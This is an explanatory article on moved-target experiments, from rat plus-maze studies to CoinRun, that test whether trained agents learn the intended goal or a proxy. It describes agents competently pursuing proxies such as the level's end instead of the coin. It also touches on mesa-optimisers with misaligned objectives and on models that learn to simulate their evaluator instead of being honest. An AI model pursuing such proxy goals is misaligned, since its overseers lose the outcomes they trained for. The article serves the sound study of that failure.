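# Moving the target: navigation experiments on whether trained networks learn the goal or a proxy for it

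## What the test is and what it can tell apart

A moved-target test is an experiment on a learning agent, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a laboratory animal. The experimenter trains the agent to reach a target that is always in the same place or small region, then moves the target and watches where the agent goes. An agent that learned to seek the target should follow it to the new place, while one that learned to go to the old place will go there again, possibly as skilfully as it did in training. AI safety researchers use the test to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Many of the experiments use small video games and mazes, where a person can easily see which of two places the agent is heading for.

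### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of the artificial agents in these experiments learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and everything else is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of the maze or its own coordinates, and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the next observation. An episode is one run from a starting position to the target or to a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and training aims to make the expected return as high as possible. Many algorithms also give later rewards slightly less weight. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

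*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses mazes of eight by eight squares. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives −0.1, and the episode ends after at most 200 steps. Without discounting, an agent that arrives in six steps receives 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in total. These rewards favour reaching the object, and reaching it quickly, but they don't specify how to recognise it.

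An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. For a tiny grid, the policy could be a lookup table, but in most of the experiments it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that actions with better consequences become more likely.

Many of these networks have two outputs. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts future reward. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the actor uses an error signal from the critic to improve the policy. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.5 from some square. The agent receives a reward of −0.1 for taking a step and lands on a square from which the critic predicts 0.6. The sum, −0.1 + 0.6, matches the earlier prediction, so the error is zero. If the agent had walked into a wall and stayed put, the sum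 would have been −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, and the shortfall of 0.1 would make that move less likely next time. The critic learns from the same episodes as the actor, so it is not an independent check on what the reward was for.

An agent trained on a single fixed maze would learn little more than one route, so experimenters use a program to generate many levels. A level is one layout of a game or maze, including the positions of the target and the agent. In Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels, a random seed determines each level's layout, visual appearance and starting positions. Under the standard protocol, described in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), an agent trains on 200 levels in easy mode or 500 in hard mode and is then tested on levels from the generator's full range. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues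 (2022) normally trained agents on 100,000 levels of their modified Procgen games.

The standard test uses unseen levels from the same generator as the training levels. If that generator always puts the target in the top right corner, an agent that ignores the target and heads for the corner gets a perfect score, no matter how many levels there are. A moved-target test changes the generator so that the target appears elsewhere.

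### Why a correct reward can leave the goal open

Training changes a policy only through the rewards the agent collects. When two features coincide in every training level, such as the target and the corner, the agent gets the same reward for pursuing either. The intended goal is what the training reward is given for, here reaching the target. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not in some new situations.

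*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines when a level distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy. Let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and V′(π, θ) its expected return under the proxy goal. The level fails to distinguish the two goals if every policy that maximises V′(π, θ) also maximises V(π, θ). Training in such a level cannot penalise a policy that pursues the proxy goal as well as possible, because that policy also earns the highest possible return under the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that maximises V′(π, θ) falls short of the highest possible V(π, θ) by more than a chosen margin.

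The reward function in this account is correct throughout. It would penalise corner-seeking in any level where going to the corner missed the target, but training includes no such level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the result more generally. If the training situations don't distinguish the training objective from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that optimises the different one in other situations. The paper mainly applies this to question answering, where an agent rewarded by an evaluator may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of learning to be honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training.

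When the goal and a proxy coincide throughout training, a network may learn either one, because both earn the same reward. Which one it learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, meaning whatever makes some solutions easier for them to find than others. That bias is hard to predict from first principles, which is why experiments are needed.

### Three policies on a five-by-five grid

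An open five-by-five grid is enough to show the logic of the test. The coordinates (4,1) mean column 4, row 1, counting from the bottom left. A move into the outer edge leaves the agent in place. The rewards are the same as in Brown and Young, but here an episode lasts at most six steps. In training, the agent always starts at (1,1) and the target is always at (4,4).

This training could produce any of these three policies. Policy A takes a shortest path to the target, wherever the target is. Policy B takes a shortest path to square (4,4), whatever is there. Policy C ignores the observation and always moves right three times, then up three times. On the training level, all three reach the target in six steps, for a return of 0.5. Six steps is the minimum, so more training on this level gives no reason to prefer one policy over another.

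If the target is moved to (1,4), straight above the start, an agent following policy A walks up three squares and reaches the target. Under policy C, the agent goes along the bottom row to (4,1), then up to (4,4), and misses the target. Under policy B, the agent takes a shortest path from (1,1) to (4,4). Each such path consists of three moves right and three moves up in some order, so there are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 of them. Only one, which begins with all three upward moves, crosses (1,4). If the agent chooses evenly among the 20 paths, it collects the target by accident in 5% of runs.

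In the next case, the target is back at (4,4) and the agent starts at (5,1), in the bottom right corner. A and B both move the agent one square left and three up, reaching the target in four steps. Under C, the three moves right have no effect because the agent is already at the edge. The three moves up then take it to (5,4), and the episode ends with the agent one square to the right of the target.

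| Policy | Training: start (1,1), target (4,4) | Target moved to (1,4) | Start moved to (5,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: go to the target | Arrives in 6 steps, return 0.5 | Arrives in 3 steps, return 0.8 | Arrives in 4 steps, return 0.7 |
| B: go to square (4,4) | Arrives in 6 steps, return 0.5 | Ends at (4,4), return −0.6; accidental hit in 5% of runs, return 0.8 | Arrives in 4 steps, return 0.7 |
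| C: right three times, up three times | Arrives in 6 steps, return 0.5 | Ends at (4,4), return −0.6 | Ends at (5,4), return −0.6 |

Moving the target separates A from B. It does little to separate B from C, since under both policies the agent normally finishes on the old square with the same poor return. An experimenter who ran only this test and found the agent at (4,4) could not tell whether it had learned to reach that square or just to repeat a sequence of moves. Moving the start separates B from C but does not show that B ignores the target, so a full diagnosis requires both changes.

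Langosco and colleagues laid out the same possibilities on a 20 by 20 grid, using scripted trajectories instead of trained networks. Their memorised route differs from policy C only in what the agent does from an unfamiliar start. It moves at random for 50 steps, but if it stumbles onto its old path, it follows that path to the goal. Anyone who watched only those runs would credit the agent with a skill it lacks. In the larger games, generated levels largely replace moving the start, because an agent can't get through thousands of different layouts with a fixed sequence of moves. An agent that does well across them has some general ability to navigate, but this doesn't show whether it is heading for the goal or a proxy.

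### Accidental hits

The 5% in the example is low because of where the experimenter moved the target. If the target were at (2,2), 12 of the 20 paths would cross it, and policy B would collect it in 60% of runs while still ignoring it. At (5,5), B would never collect it. The rate also depends on how the agent picks its route. An agent that chose "up" or "right" with equal probability at each step would pass through (1,4) in one run out of eight. An agent that always went up first would reach (1,4) every time in the minimum three steps, so a test with the target there could not distinguish it from A. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their distinguishing levels only "possibly" distinguishing because some policies, like this one, are perfect for the proxy goal and also happen to do well on the intended one.

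A hit rate therefore means little without a baseline, the rate at which an agent that ignored the target would have hit it anyway. Langosco and colleagues computed a baseline for their coin-collecting game by treating the coin as invisible and measuring how often the agent would have run into it. In a maze with exactly one route between any two squares, the baseline for a randomly placed target is roughly the share of squares that lie on the route to the target's old location.

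The baseline also gives a rough estimate of how often the agent really went for the target. Suppose it pursued and reached the target in a share p of runs and behaved like B in the rest. If the baseline is b, the hit rate is h = p + (1 − p)b, so p = (h − b)/(1 − b). With 43 hits in 100 runs, p is 0.40 if the baseline is 5% but only 0.05 if it is 40%, and 100 runs are too few to tell 0.05 from zero. Testing at several locations, including some well away from the old route, is worthwhile.

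### Wrong goal, lost ability or wrong reward

Policy B with the target moved is a small example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation stays competent but acts as if pursuing a proxy goal. Policy C with the start moved is a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or acts aimlessly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) informally draws the same distinction, between a policy that acts incompetently outside its training conditions and one that competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one. It is harder to decide how much evidence justifies speaking of a "goal" at all, and researchers have proposed formal criteria for this.

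Both failures produce a low return, so the experimenter cannot distinguish them by return alone and has to record where the agent went. Brown and Young put two objects in each test maze and count how often the agent reaches each one first. They separately count the episodes in which it reaches neither within 200 steps.

The term "goal misgeneralisation" is easy to apply too freely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of goal misgeneralisation in which an agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal. The policy is a decision tree, so a person can see from its rules, without running a test, that it solves the training layout but not the general task. This is an advantage over neural networks, which nobody can read in this way. But knowing that the rules don't generalise is not enough to tell how the agent will fail when the goal and the lava move. If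 the agent avoids the relocated lava and goes to the old goal square, it has misgeneralised its goal. If it gets stuck against a wall, it has lost its ability to do the task, which is better called a "capability failure".

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Training on more varied starts would expose the weakness of policy C but would not change B, which already copes with a new start. The 2022 paper on the alignment problem raises the possibility that improving an agent's model of its surroundings does harm, because an agent that plans with a better model can pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe an agent at Google DeepMind that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. It trained alongside an expert bot that did so, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers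 substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although it could observe its own negative rewards. According to the companion website to *Goal Misgeneralization*, it did far worse than a random policy. An agent that could no longer make sense of its surroundings would probably have lost less reward.

A misspecified reward is another kind of fault, in which the designer rewards something other than what they want and the agent may deliver it. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation by the agent's return on the reward it was trained with, which is high for the unwanted behaviour if the reward is misspecified and low if the agent has misgeneralised its goal. Suppose the designer of the grid had mistakenly given +1 for standing on (4,4) instead of for reaching the target. With the target at (1,4), policy B would still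 score 0.5, while policy A, which does what the designer wanted, would score −0.6, and the fault would be in the reward. Under the actual reward, B scores −0.6 on most runs, so the fault is in what the agent learned.

The two faults can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a designer may specify the goal imperfectly, and the agent may then generalise badly even from that. Games with a coin or a piece of cheese are useful partly because they avoid this complication. A line of code gives the reward when one visible event occurs, and anyone can check that the code is right.

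## Earlier tests on rats and on navigation networks

In the 1940s, psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns when it is trained to run a maze. Followers of Clark Hull believed that the rat forms habits, each linking a stimulus to a movement. Edward Tolman believed that it learns how the parts of its surroundings are related and comes to expect food in a particular place. A rat that runs straight to the food fits both theories, so experimenters had to change something after training and see where the rat went.

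The experiments involve three strategies. In place learning, the animal goes to a location it recognises from its surroundings as a whole. In response learning, it makes a fixed movement, such as a right turn at the junction. In cue learning, it approaches a visible object. On the five-by-five grid, policy A, which follows the target, is a cue learner, policy B is a place learner, and policy C is a response learner.

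### Place against turn in the plus-maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) tested rats in a plus-maze, which has four arms in the shape of a cross. The rats started from the north or south arm and found food in the east or west arm. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes two versions of the task. In the place version, the food stayed in one arm whichever arm the rat started from. In the response version, the food switched arms when the start did, so the same turn always led to it. The rats learned the place version much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that heading for the goal was "simpler and more primitive" than turning right.

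This result shows which rule rats learn more readily when only one of the two works, but not which they use when both work. Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and his co-author McCutchan tested that case. The starting arm and the food arm never changed for their rats. The surroundings were plain except for a ten-inch reflective disc just outside the maze. When Blodgett and McCutchan moved the disc to the opposite side of the room, most rats still made their usual turn.

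Goodman points out that, with only one landmark, a rat that followed the disc might simply have been running towards a visible object. The experiment therefore tested whether rats repeated a turn or followed a cue, and gave little evidence about whether they had learned a place. Later experimenters put many objects around the maze and, instead of moving them, started the rat from the opposite arm.

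Suppose a rat starts in the north arm throughout training, with both the food and a visible marker in the west arm, so it always turns right. If it then starts from the south, a place learner and a cue learner both go west, and a response learner goes east. If it starts from the north again but the marker is in the east arm, the cue learner goes east and the other two go west. As on the grid, separating all three requires both probes.

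Laboratories ran plus-maze experiments for about a decade, with conflicting results. Goodman attributes much of the conflict to differences in conditions. Rats favoured places when there was plenty to see around the maze, and turns when there was little to see or when they were stressed. They learned places quickly when trials were 30 seconds apart and slowly when they were 15 to 30 minutes apart, and the reverse was true for turns. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats use whatever relevant cues the maze offers, and are not by nature either place learners or response learners.

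### The same rats, tested twice

The amount of training also matters. In *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine differentially affects expression of place*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats to run from one start box to one baited arm, four times a day for 14 days. On days 8 and 16, after about 28 and 56 training runs, they placed each rat in the opposite start box for a single test run.

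Three minutes before each probe, the experimenters injected either salt solution or lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into one of two brain regions. One was the hippocampus, which many researchers associate with memory for places. The other was part of the caudate nucleus, in the striatum, which they associate with habits. The rats had trained without the drug, so it could affect only how they used what they had already learned.

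| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt solution | Went to the old place | Made the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Made the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the old place | Went to the old place |

The undrugged rats switched from a place strategy on the first probe to a response strategy on the second, although their behaviour in training did not show the change. An experimenter who ran only one probe would have classified the rats by the strategy they used on it and missed the switch.

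The caudate result on day 16 is the most informative. These rats had trained just as long as the undrugged ones, but with the caudate inactivated they went to the place where the food had been. They still remembered that place, even though the turning habit would otherwise have controlled their choice. The hippocampus result on day 8 suggests that the habit was still weak then, since rats that could not rely on place memory showed no preference for either arm.

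The shift from place to turn is common but not universal. Goodman describes an experiment in which a second memory task during training prevented the shift. In water-filled mazes, rats often show no initial preference or start by relying on the turn, possibly because swimming is stressful. Some studies find the shift only in male rats.

### Moving a visible platform

Many experiments on place and cue use a pool of cloudy water with a platform that the rat can climb onto. If the platform is just below the surface, the rat has to remember where it is. If the platform is visible, the rat can also swim towards it by sight. In 1994 McDonald and White trained rats in such a pool and then moved the visible platform, which is a moved-target test in the strict sense.

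Ferbinteanu, Ray and McDonald (2003), in *Both dorsal and ventral hippocampus contribute to spatial learning in Long–Evans rats*, cite that experiment for the usual outcome. Half of the intact rats go to the visible cue and half to the old location, while rats with a damaged hippocampus mostly go to the cue. In their earlier work, partial damage to either the upper part of the hippocampus (on average 36% of its volume) or the lower part (46%) was enough to produce this preference.

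Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the region that includes Packard and McGaugh's caudate site, has the opposite effect and makes rats favour place, according to earlier findings cited by Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020) in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*. The roles of the hippocampus and striatum are probably less distinct than this suggests. According to the review *Striatal and hippocampal contributions to flexible navigation in rats and humans* (2020), early studies often used large lesions that did not separate different parts of the striatum, which also contributes to flexible behaviour.

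An even split between cue and place is also ambiguous. Half the rats may be firm cue learners and the other half firm place learners, or every rat may hold both strategies in near balance, so that small influences determine which one it uses. One probe per rat cannot distinguish these cases. The same problem arises with a trained network that reaches a moved target in half its runs, but the experimenter can repeat an identical run many times with a network, which isn't possible with a rat.

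### A model of the competition

In a variant of the pool task by Pearce and colleagues, a landmark stood at a fixed offset from the hidden platform, and the experimenters moved both every four trials. On the first trial after a move, rats with hippocampal damage found the platform faster than intact rats, which lingered at its previous location. The damaged rats improved little within each set of four trials, but they improved from one set to the next as they learned where the platform lay relative to the landmark. The intact rats had some reason to return to the platform's last location, because it was still there on three of every four trials.

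Geerts and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a reinforcement-learning agent that has two systems for estimating how good each action is. The first, which models the dorsolateral striatum, receives the distance and direction of landmarks relative to the agent's body and learns from reward-prediction errors. What it has learned still applies when the landmark and platform move together.

The second system stands for the hippocampus and works with locations. For each pair of locations s and s′, it learns how often the agent will visit s′ in the future if it is now at s, giving less weight to later visits:

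M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′)], with s₀ = s.

Here 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is at s′ at time t, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this table the successor representation. The system separately learns a reward R(s′) for each location and combines the two to calculate a location's value, V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′).

For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of three squares always moves right, stops at the third square and has a discount factor of 0.9. The entries of M for the first square are then 1, 0.9 and 0.81. With a reward of 1 on the third square, the first square has a value of 0.81. If the reward moves to the second square, the agent only has to correct two entries in R to get the first square's new value of 0.9, without learning the corridor again.

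This lets the place system adapt quickly, but only after the agent reaches the old location and finds nothing there. Until then, R still contains the old reward and draws the agent back. The simulated agents lingered at the previous platform location, as the intact rats did, and switching off the place system removed the effect.

The model then combines the two estimates in a weighted average:

Q = P · Q(place) + (1 − P) · Q(landmark).

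The weight P depends on how reliable each system has recently been, measured by how well the landmark system has predicted reward and how well the place system has predicted future locations. Moving the platform does not change the layout of the pool, so it does not in itself make the place system count as less reliable. The agent can therefore give the place system a large weight while that system points to the wrong spot.

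The same model reproduces the shift from place to turn in the plus-maze. The place system is more reliable at first because the agent has already explored the maze without reward, and the other system catches up as its errors shrink. The eventual switch also depends on a bias that Geerts and colleagues built in towards the system that needs less computation. The fit shows that competition between two learners is enough to produce the rats' behaviour, but it doesn't establish that rat brains settle the competition in this way.

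Their simulations include two further findings that matter for interpreting a moved-target test. One comes from an experiment by Kosaki and colleagues, in which intact rats switched from the place strategy to the turn if they had eaten their fill of the reward food before the probe. Rats with hippocampal damage relied on the turn whether or not they were full. Of the two strategies, only going to the old place depended on how much the animal wanted the food.

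The other finding is blocking, in which learning one predictor of reward hinders learning a second. In the simulation, an agent first learned to find a hidden platform using one landmark. A second landmark then appeared beside the first. When the first was removed, the agent took longer to find the platform because it had learned little about the second. The first landmark already predicted the reward, which left almost no prediction error to learn from. Experiments on people show the same effect for landmarks but not for the boundaries of an enclosure. If a network learns a proxy early in training, blocking could keep it from learning about the target.

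### A navigation network with fixed and random goals

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) varied the start, the target and the maze for a neural network, as psychologists had done for rats. They simplified an actor-critic network that Mirowski and colleagues had published in 2017. Its input was a first-person view of a simulated maze. Each time the agent reached the goal, it received a reward of +10 and went back to a start position in the same maze, with the goal unmoved. It had 1,200 steps to reach the goal as often as it could.

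The researchers used two measures to test whether the network remembered the goal after finding it. The latency ratio is the time the agent takes to reach the goal the first time, divided by the average time it takes on later visits. If an agent first arrives at step 300 and returns at steps 400, 500 and 600, the ratio is 300/100 = 3. The distance ratio is the distance the agent travels on its return visits, divided by the approximate length of the shortest paths, so a perfect navigator scores 1.

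| Goal | Start | Maze | Latency ratio | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Expected near 1 | Near 1 |
| Fixed | Random | Fixed | Expected near 1 | Near 1 |
| Random | Fixed | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Random | Random | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Random | Random | Random | Near 1 | Far above 1 |

With a fixed goal in a fixed maze, the network took nearly the shortest path, even from random starts. Its latency ratio was near 1, as expected, because it had learned the goal's location in training and did not need to search for it. When the goal changed from episode to episode, the network returned to it faster than it had first found it, but by roundabout routes. When the maze changed as well, the latency ratio was again near 1, this time because finding the goal once did not help the network find it again.

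The last combination was the clear failure. Unfamiliar mazes do not fully explain it, because the ten test mazes in that comparison were among the 1,000 on which the network had trained. On 100 unseen mazes, Dhiman and colleagues also found no measurable use of remembered locations. Increasing the number of training mazes from 10 to 100 raised the reward, but increasing it further to 500 and 1,000 brought no significant gain. They suggest that the network had learned only a general way of exploring.

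They also tried the network on two simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal. It took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in the first (±12.8 points) and 42.6% in the second (±35.1 points), though the second figure is too uncertain to show much. In the first maze, the agent tended to set off in the direction it was facing, which is closer to response learning than to using a map. Rats can do better at a comparable task. When Ferbinteanu and colleagues moved a hidden platform every day but left the pool unchanged, even rats with hippocampal damage found the platform considerably faster by the last few of the day's eight swims.

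This was a capability failure, since the network explored inefficiently and nothing indicates that it was heading for a different goal. The results also date from 2018 and cover only one network design, trained on at most a hundredth as many levels as Langosco and colleagues normally used four years later.

Dhiman and colleagues never trained a network with a fixed goal and then tested it with the goal moved. At each stage, the goal was either fixed in both training and testing or random in both. Their near-perfect scores with a fixed goal therefore do not show whether, if the goal had moved, the network would have gone to its new location or its old one.

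The rat experiments suggest that even moving the goal would have answered only part of that question. A rat that makes the old turn may still know the place, and a network that goes to the old corner may still have learned to recognise the target. The test shows which strategy guides behaviour during the test. To find the other strategy, Packard and McGaugh had to disable the dominant one. Researchers later looked for competing strategies inside a maze network that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

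## The 2019 proposals and the CoinRun experiment

AI safety researchers came to the moved-target test from a theoretical worry about what goes on inside a trained network. In June 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which considered what would follow if a network were itself an optimiser, searching for the actions that best serve some objective. They called this mesa-optimisation and asked how the network's objective might differ from the one its designers had trained it on. Specialists then knew of no experiment in which a network had kept its skills in a new situation and used them for the wrong goal.

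### Hubinger's maze and Barnett's keys

In September 2019 Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, proposed an experiment that could supply one. An agent would train on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then be tested in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. Getting lost would mean that the agent's ability had not carried over, while reaching the exit would mean that it had learned what its designers intended. Hubinger was most interested in the possibility that it would navigate skilfully to the arrow.

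In this design the place is the intended goal and the object is the proxy, the reverse of the later coin and cheese experiments. One commenter could not tell at first whether the agent was supposed to leave the maze or find the arrow. A network trained only on the small mazes would have no more information than the commenter about which goal was intended.

Hubinger believed that existing methods could produce such a failure, though he called this a questionable assumption. He expected networks to favour proxies that are easy to pursue and simple to describe in terms of what the network observes. He also expected proxies that produce the reward as a side effect to appear before those that require planning. For example, a cleaning robot might learn to sweep as often as possible, which cleans the room as a side effect.

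The main reason no one had given a demonstration was that the networks were not capable enough. An agent can pursue a wrong goal skilfully in a new maze only if its skills carry over to new mazes, and the network that Dhiman and colleagues had tested a year earlier explored unfamiliar mazes inefficiently. Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal, replied to Hubinger that the network would more likely than not fail altogether in a larger maze.

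The experiment could also show something trivial, since it is unsurprising that a network picks a proxy that the experimenter built to match the reward perfectly in training. Hubinger therefore wanted an environment natural enough to suggest that the problem arises without anyone arranging it, but simple enough that the experimenter could list the likely proxies and test for each. He thought the network would also need to be capable of internal search. Shah disagreed, because learned rules of thumb can also carry over to new situations, and an observer can describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal even if the network does no search.

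A few days after Hubinger's post, Matthew Barnett proposed a different environment, a grid maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest gives a reward. In training, there are many chests and few keys. An agent that simply gathers keys will keep running into chests, so gathering keys is a good proxy for opening chests. The test reverses this, with many keys and few chests. Barnett predicted that the agent would go on gathering keys it had no use for, and he compared this to people who still crave calories now that food is abundant.

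To score the result, he proposed that the experimenter write two agents by hand, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, and see which of them the trained agent resembled more. A commenter suggested letting the agent see only the five-by-five area around it. An agent that could see the whole maze might learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which would still work when keys became common.

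Koch, Langosco and colleagues turned both ideas into experiments in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They had met through AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together for research projects. Hubinger's idea became a maze with cheese and Barnett's a game of keys and chests, but the paper's best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a game that was in neither proposal. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICML, replacing the term "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralisation".

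### The game and the training

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, to measure how well agents perform on unseen levels. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The episode ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward, which is 10 in the version Langosco and colleagues used.

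CoinRun's designers put the coin at the end of every level, three years before anyone moved it to test what the agent was pursuing. This partly addresses Hubinger's worry about artificial examples. The reward and the proxy coincide perfectly, but for reasons unrelated to goal misgeneralisation, and Koch and colleagues could train on the ordinary game and modify only the test.

Their network is feed-forward and computes its outputs only from the pixels of the current picture. Once the coin scrolls out of view, the network has no record of having passed it. The actor and the critic share the layers that process the picture and have separate layers after that.

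Training used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that collects data with the current policy, then uses the critic's errors to update it. To keep learning stable, PPO gives no extra credit for changing an action's probability beyond a set range, here about 20% in either direction, before collecting new data.

The demonstration that specialists had been asking for took little computing power once someone had chosen a suitable game. The standard run covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, or 2,000 steps per level on average. It took about 30 hours on a single Nvidia V100, a graphics processor that was already several years old.

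### Moving the coin

In the test, the level generator places the coin at a random location the agent can reach. Koch and colleagues found that the trained agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Sometimes it ran into the coin on the way.

Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment. According to the website for *Goal Misgeneralization*, in the unsuccessful runs the agent reaches the end, stays there until time runs out and receives no reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) also repeated the experiment, and in *CoinRun* they show a run in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall over and over. The coin is still visible behind the agent, so lack of memory can't explain that run.

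In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compare this failure with the capability failure that resulted when they changed the contrast of the picture rather than the coin.

It is harder to establish how much the coin itself matters to the agent, because an agent can easily hit the coin by accident in CoinRun. A character that crosses the whole level from left to right passes every possible coin position and misses the coin only if it is at the wrong height. Even so, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents took the coin more often than their invisible-coin baseline predicts. The 2021 paper's claim that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" now looks slightly too strong. The coin apparently influenced the agent's behavior somewhat, but not enough to make it reliably turn back or go out of its way.

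Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline and drew a different conclusion. Their trained agent took the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple policy that moved right and jumped at random took it in 55.50%. Over that many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be chance. If the simple policy were a fair baseline, the formula p = (h − b)/(1 − b), where h is the agent's success rate and b is the baseline's, would put the share of runs in which the agent really went for the coin at 0.0363/0.445, or about 8%.

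The simple policy probably isn't a fair baseline. It has not learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it dies without collecting the coin in levels that the trained agent survives. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that better survival could account for the whole gap. The invisible-coin baseline avoids this problem because both figures come from the same trained agent, with the same skill at staying alive, so it is better evidence that the coin has some influence on the agent. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in the original paper, and that one of its authors confirmed the difference in baselines and considered their scoring reasonable.

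A hit rate of 59% should be judged against a ceiling well below 100%. Armstrong and colleagues work with Aligned AI, a company that was promoting its own proprietary training method. They used that method to train an agent to pursue the coin, after a person had picked the right goal from two candidates, and the agent still took the coin in only 71.70% of levels. Some of the misses must come from dying or getting stuck. In this version of the test, the gap between an agent that blunders rightwards and one that pursues the coin is therefore only about 16 points.

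The way the agent picks its actions during a test can matter as much as the baseline. The actor gives each action a probability, and the experimenter can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared the two methods on ordinary easy-mode CoinRun levels, with the coin at the end. A policy that pressed buttons at random earned 3.28 on average, and since the coin is worth 10, it reached the coin in about a third of the levels. Trained networks earned 5.72 when they sampled their actions, but when they always took the most probable one they earned 3.57, which is statistically indistinguishable from random play.

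Keshari's networks had trained for only 8 million steps. A policy trained for 200 million is likely to have firmer preferences, so the gap would probably be smaller. But random actions can also carry an agent into a coin it was not heading for. Anyone comparing hit rates between CoinRun experiments needs to know which levels and which rule for choosing actions each one used.

### Training with a few misplaced coins

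To test how easily the failure goes away, Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random position 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. They then tested them all with the coin always in a random position. They treated a run as a failure of the goal if the agent missed the coin and went to the end of the level, and separately counted runs in which it died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end.

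Misplacing the coin only 2% of the time made a large difference. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post, presented the same results (jbkjr is Jack Koch's user name). Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, read the chart as showing that the 2% made goal failures about a third as frequent.

This is striking because even 2% overstates how often training contradicted the proxy. If an agent that runs to the right hits a randomly placed coin about 55% of the time, as Armstrong and colleagues' simple policy did, it misses the reward in only 45% of the levels with randomly placed coins, or 0.9% of all training levels.

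So few levels may be enough because failed runs last much longer, which gives them a larger share of the training experience. Suppose a successful run takes 100 steps, and an agent that misses the coin jumps at the wall until the 1,000-step limit. In every 1,000 episodes, nine long runs would add up to 9,000 steps and 991 short ones to 99,100. The runs that contradict the proxy would then be 0.9% of the episodes but about 8% of the experience the network learns from. The length of a successful run is a guess, and nobody has tested this explanation.

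Shimi also pointed out that capability failures became more frequent as the share of misplaced coins rose. He suggested that the agent might have learned that it should do something more complicated than run right, but could not yet do it. Another possible explanation is that collecting coins is more dangerous, because an agent that climbs or turns back for a coin spends longer among the monsters than one that runs straight to the end. In either case, the fall in goal failures overstates how much more often the agent gets the coin, because some of the runs that no longer end at the wall end in death.

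In the DeepMind replication, according to the website for *Goal Misgeneralization*, one agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. When tested with the coin anywhere in the level, this agent pursued the coin and still avoided obstacles. The training positions therefore don't have to cover every test position, as long as they break the link between the coin and the very end of the level.

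Both results are encouraging, but they depend on knowing what to vary. The researchers could move the coin because they already suspected that the agent was using its position. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used their own grid worlds to examine what share of such levels different training methods need.

### "Move right" or "go to the wall"

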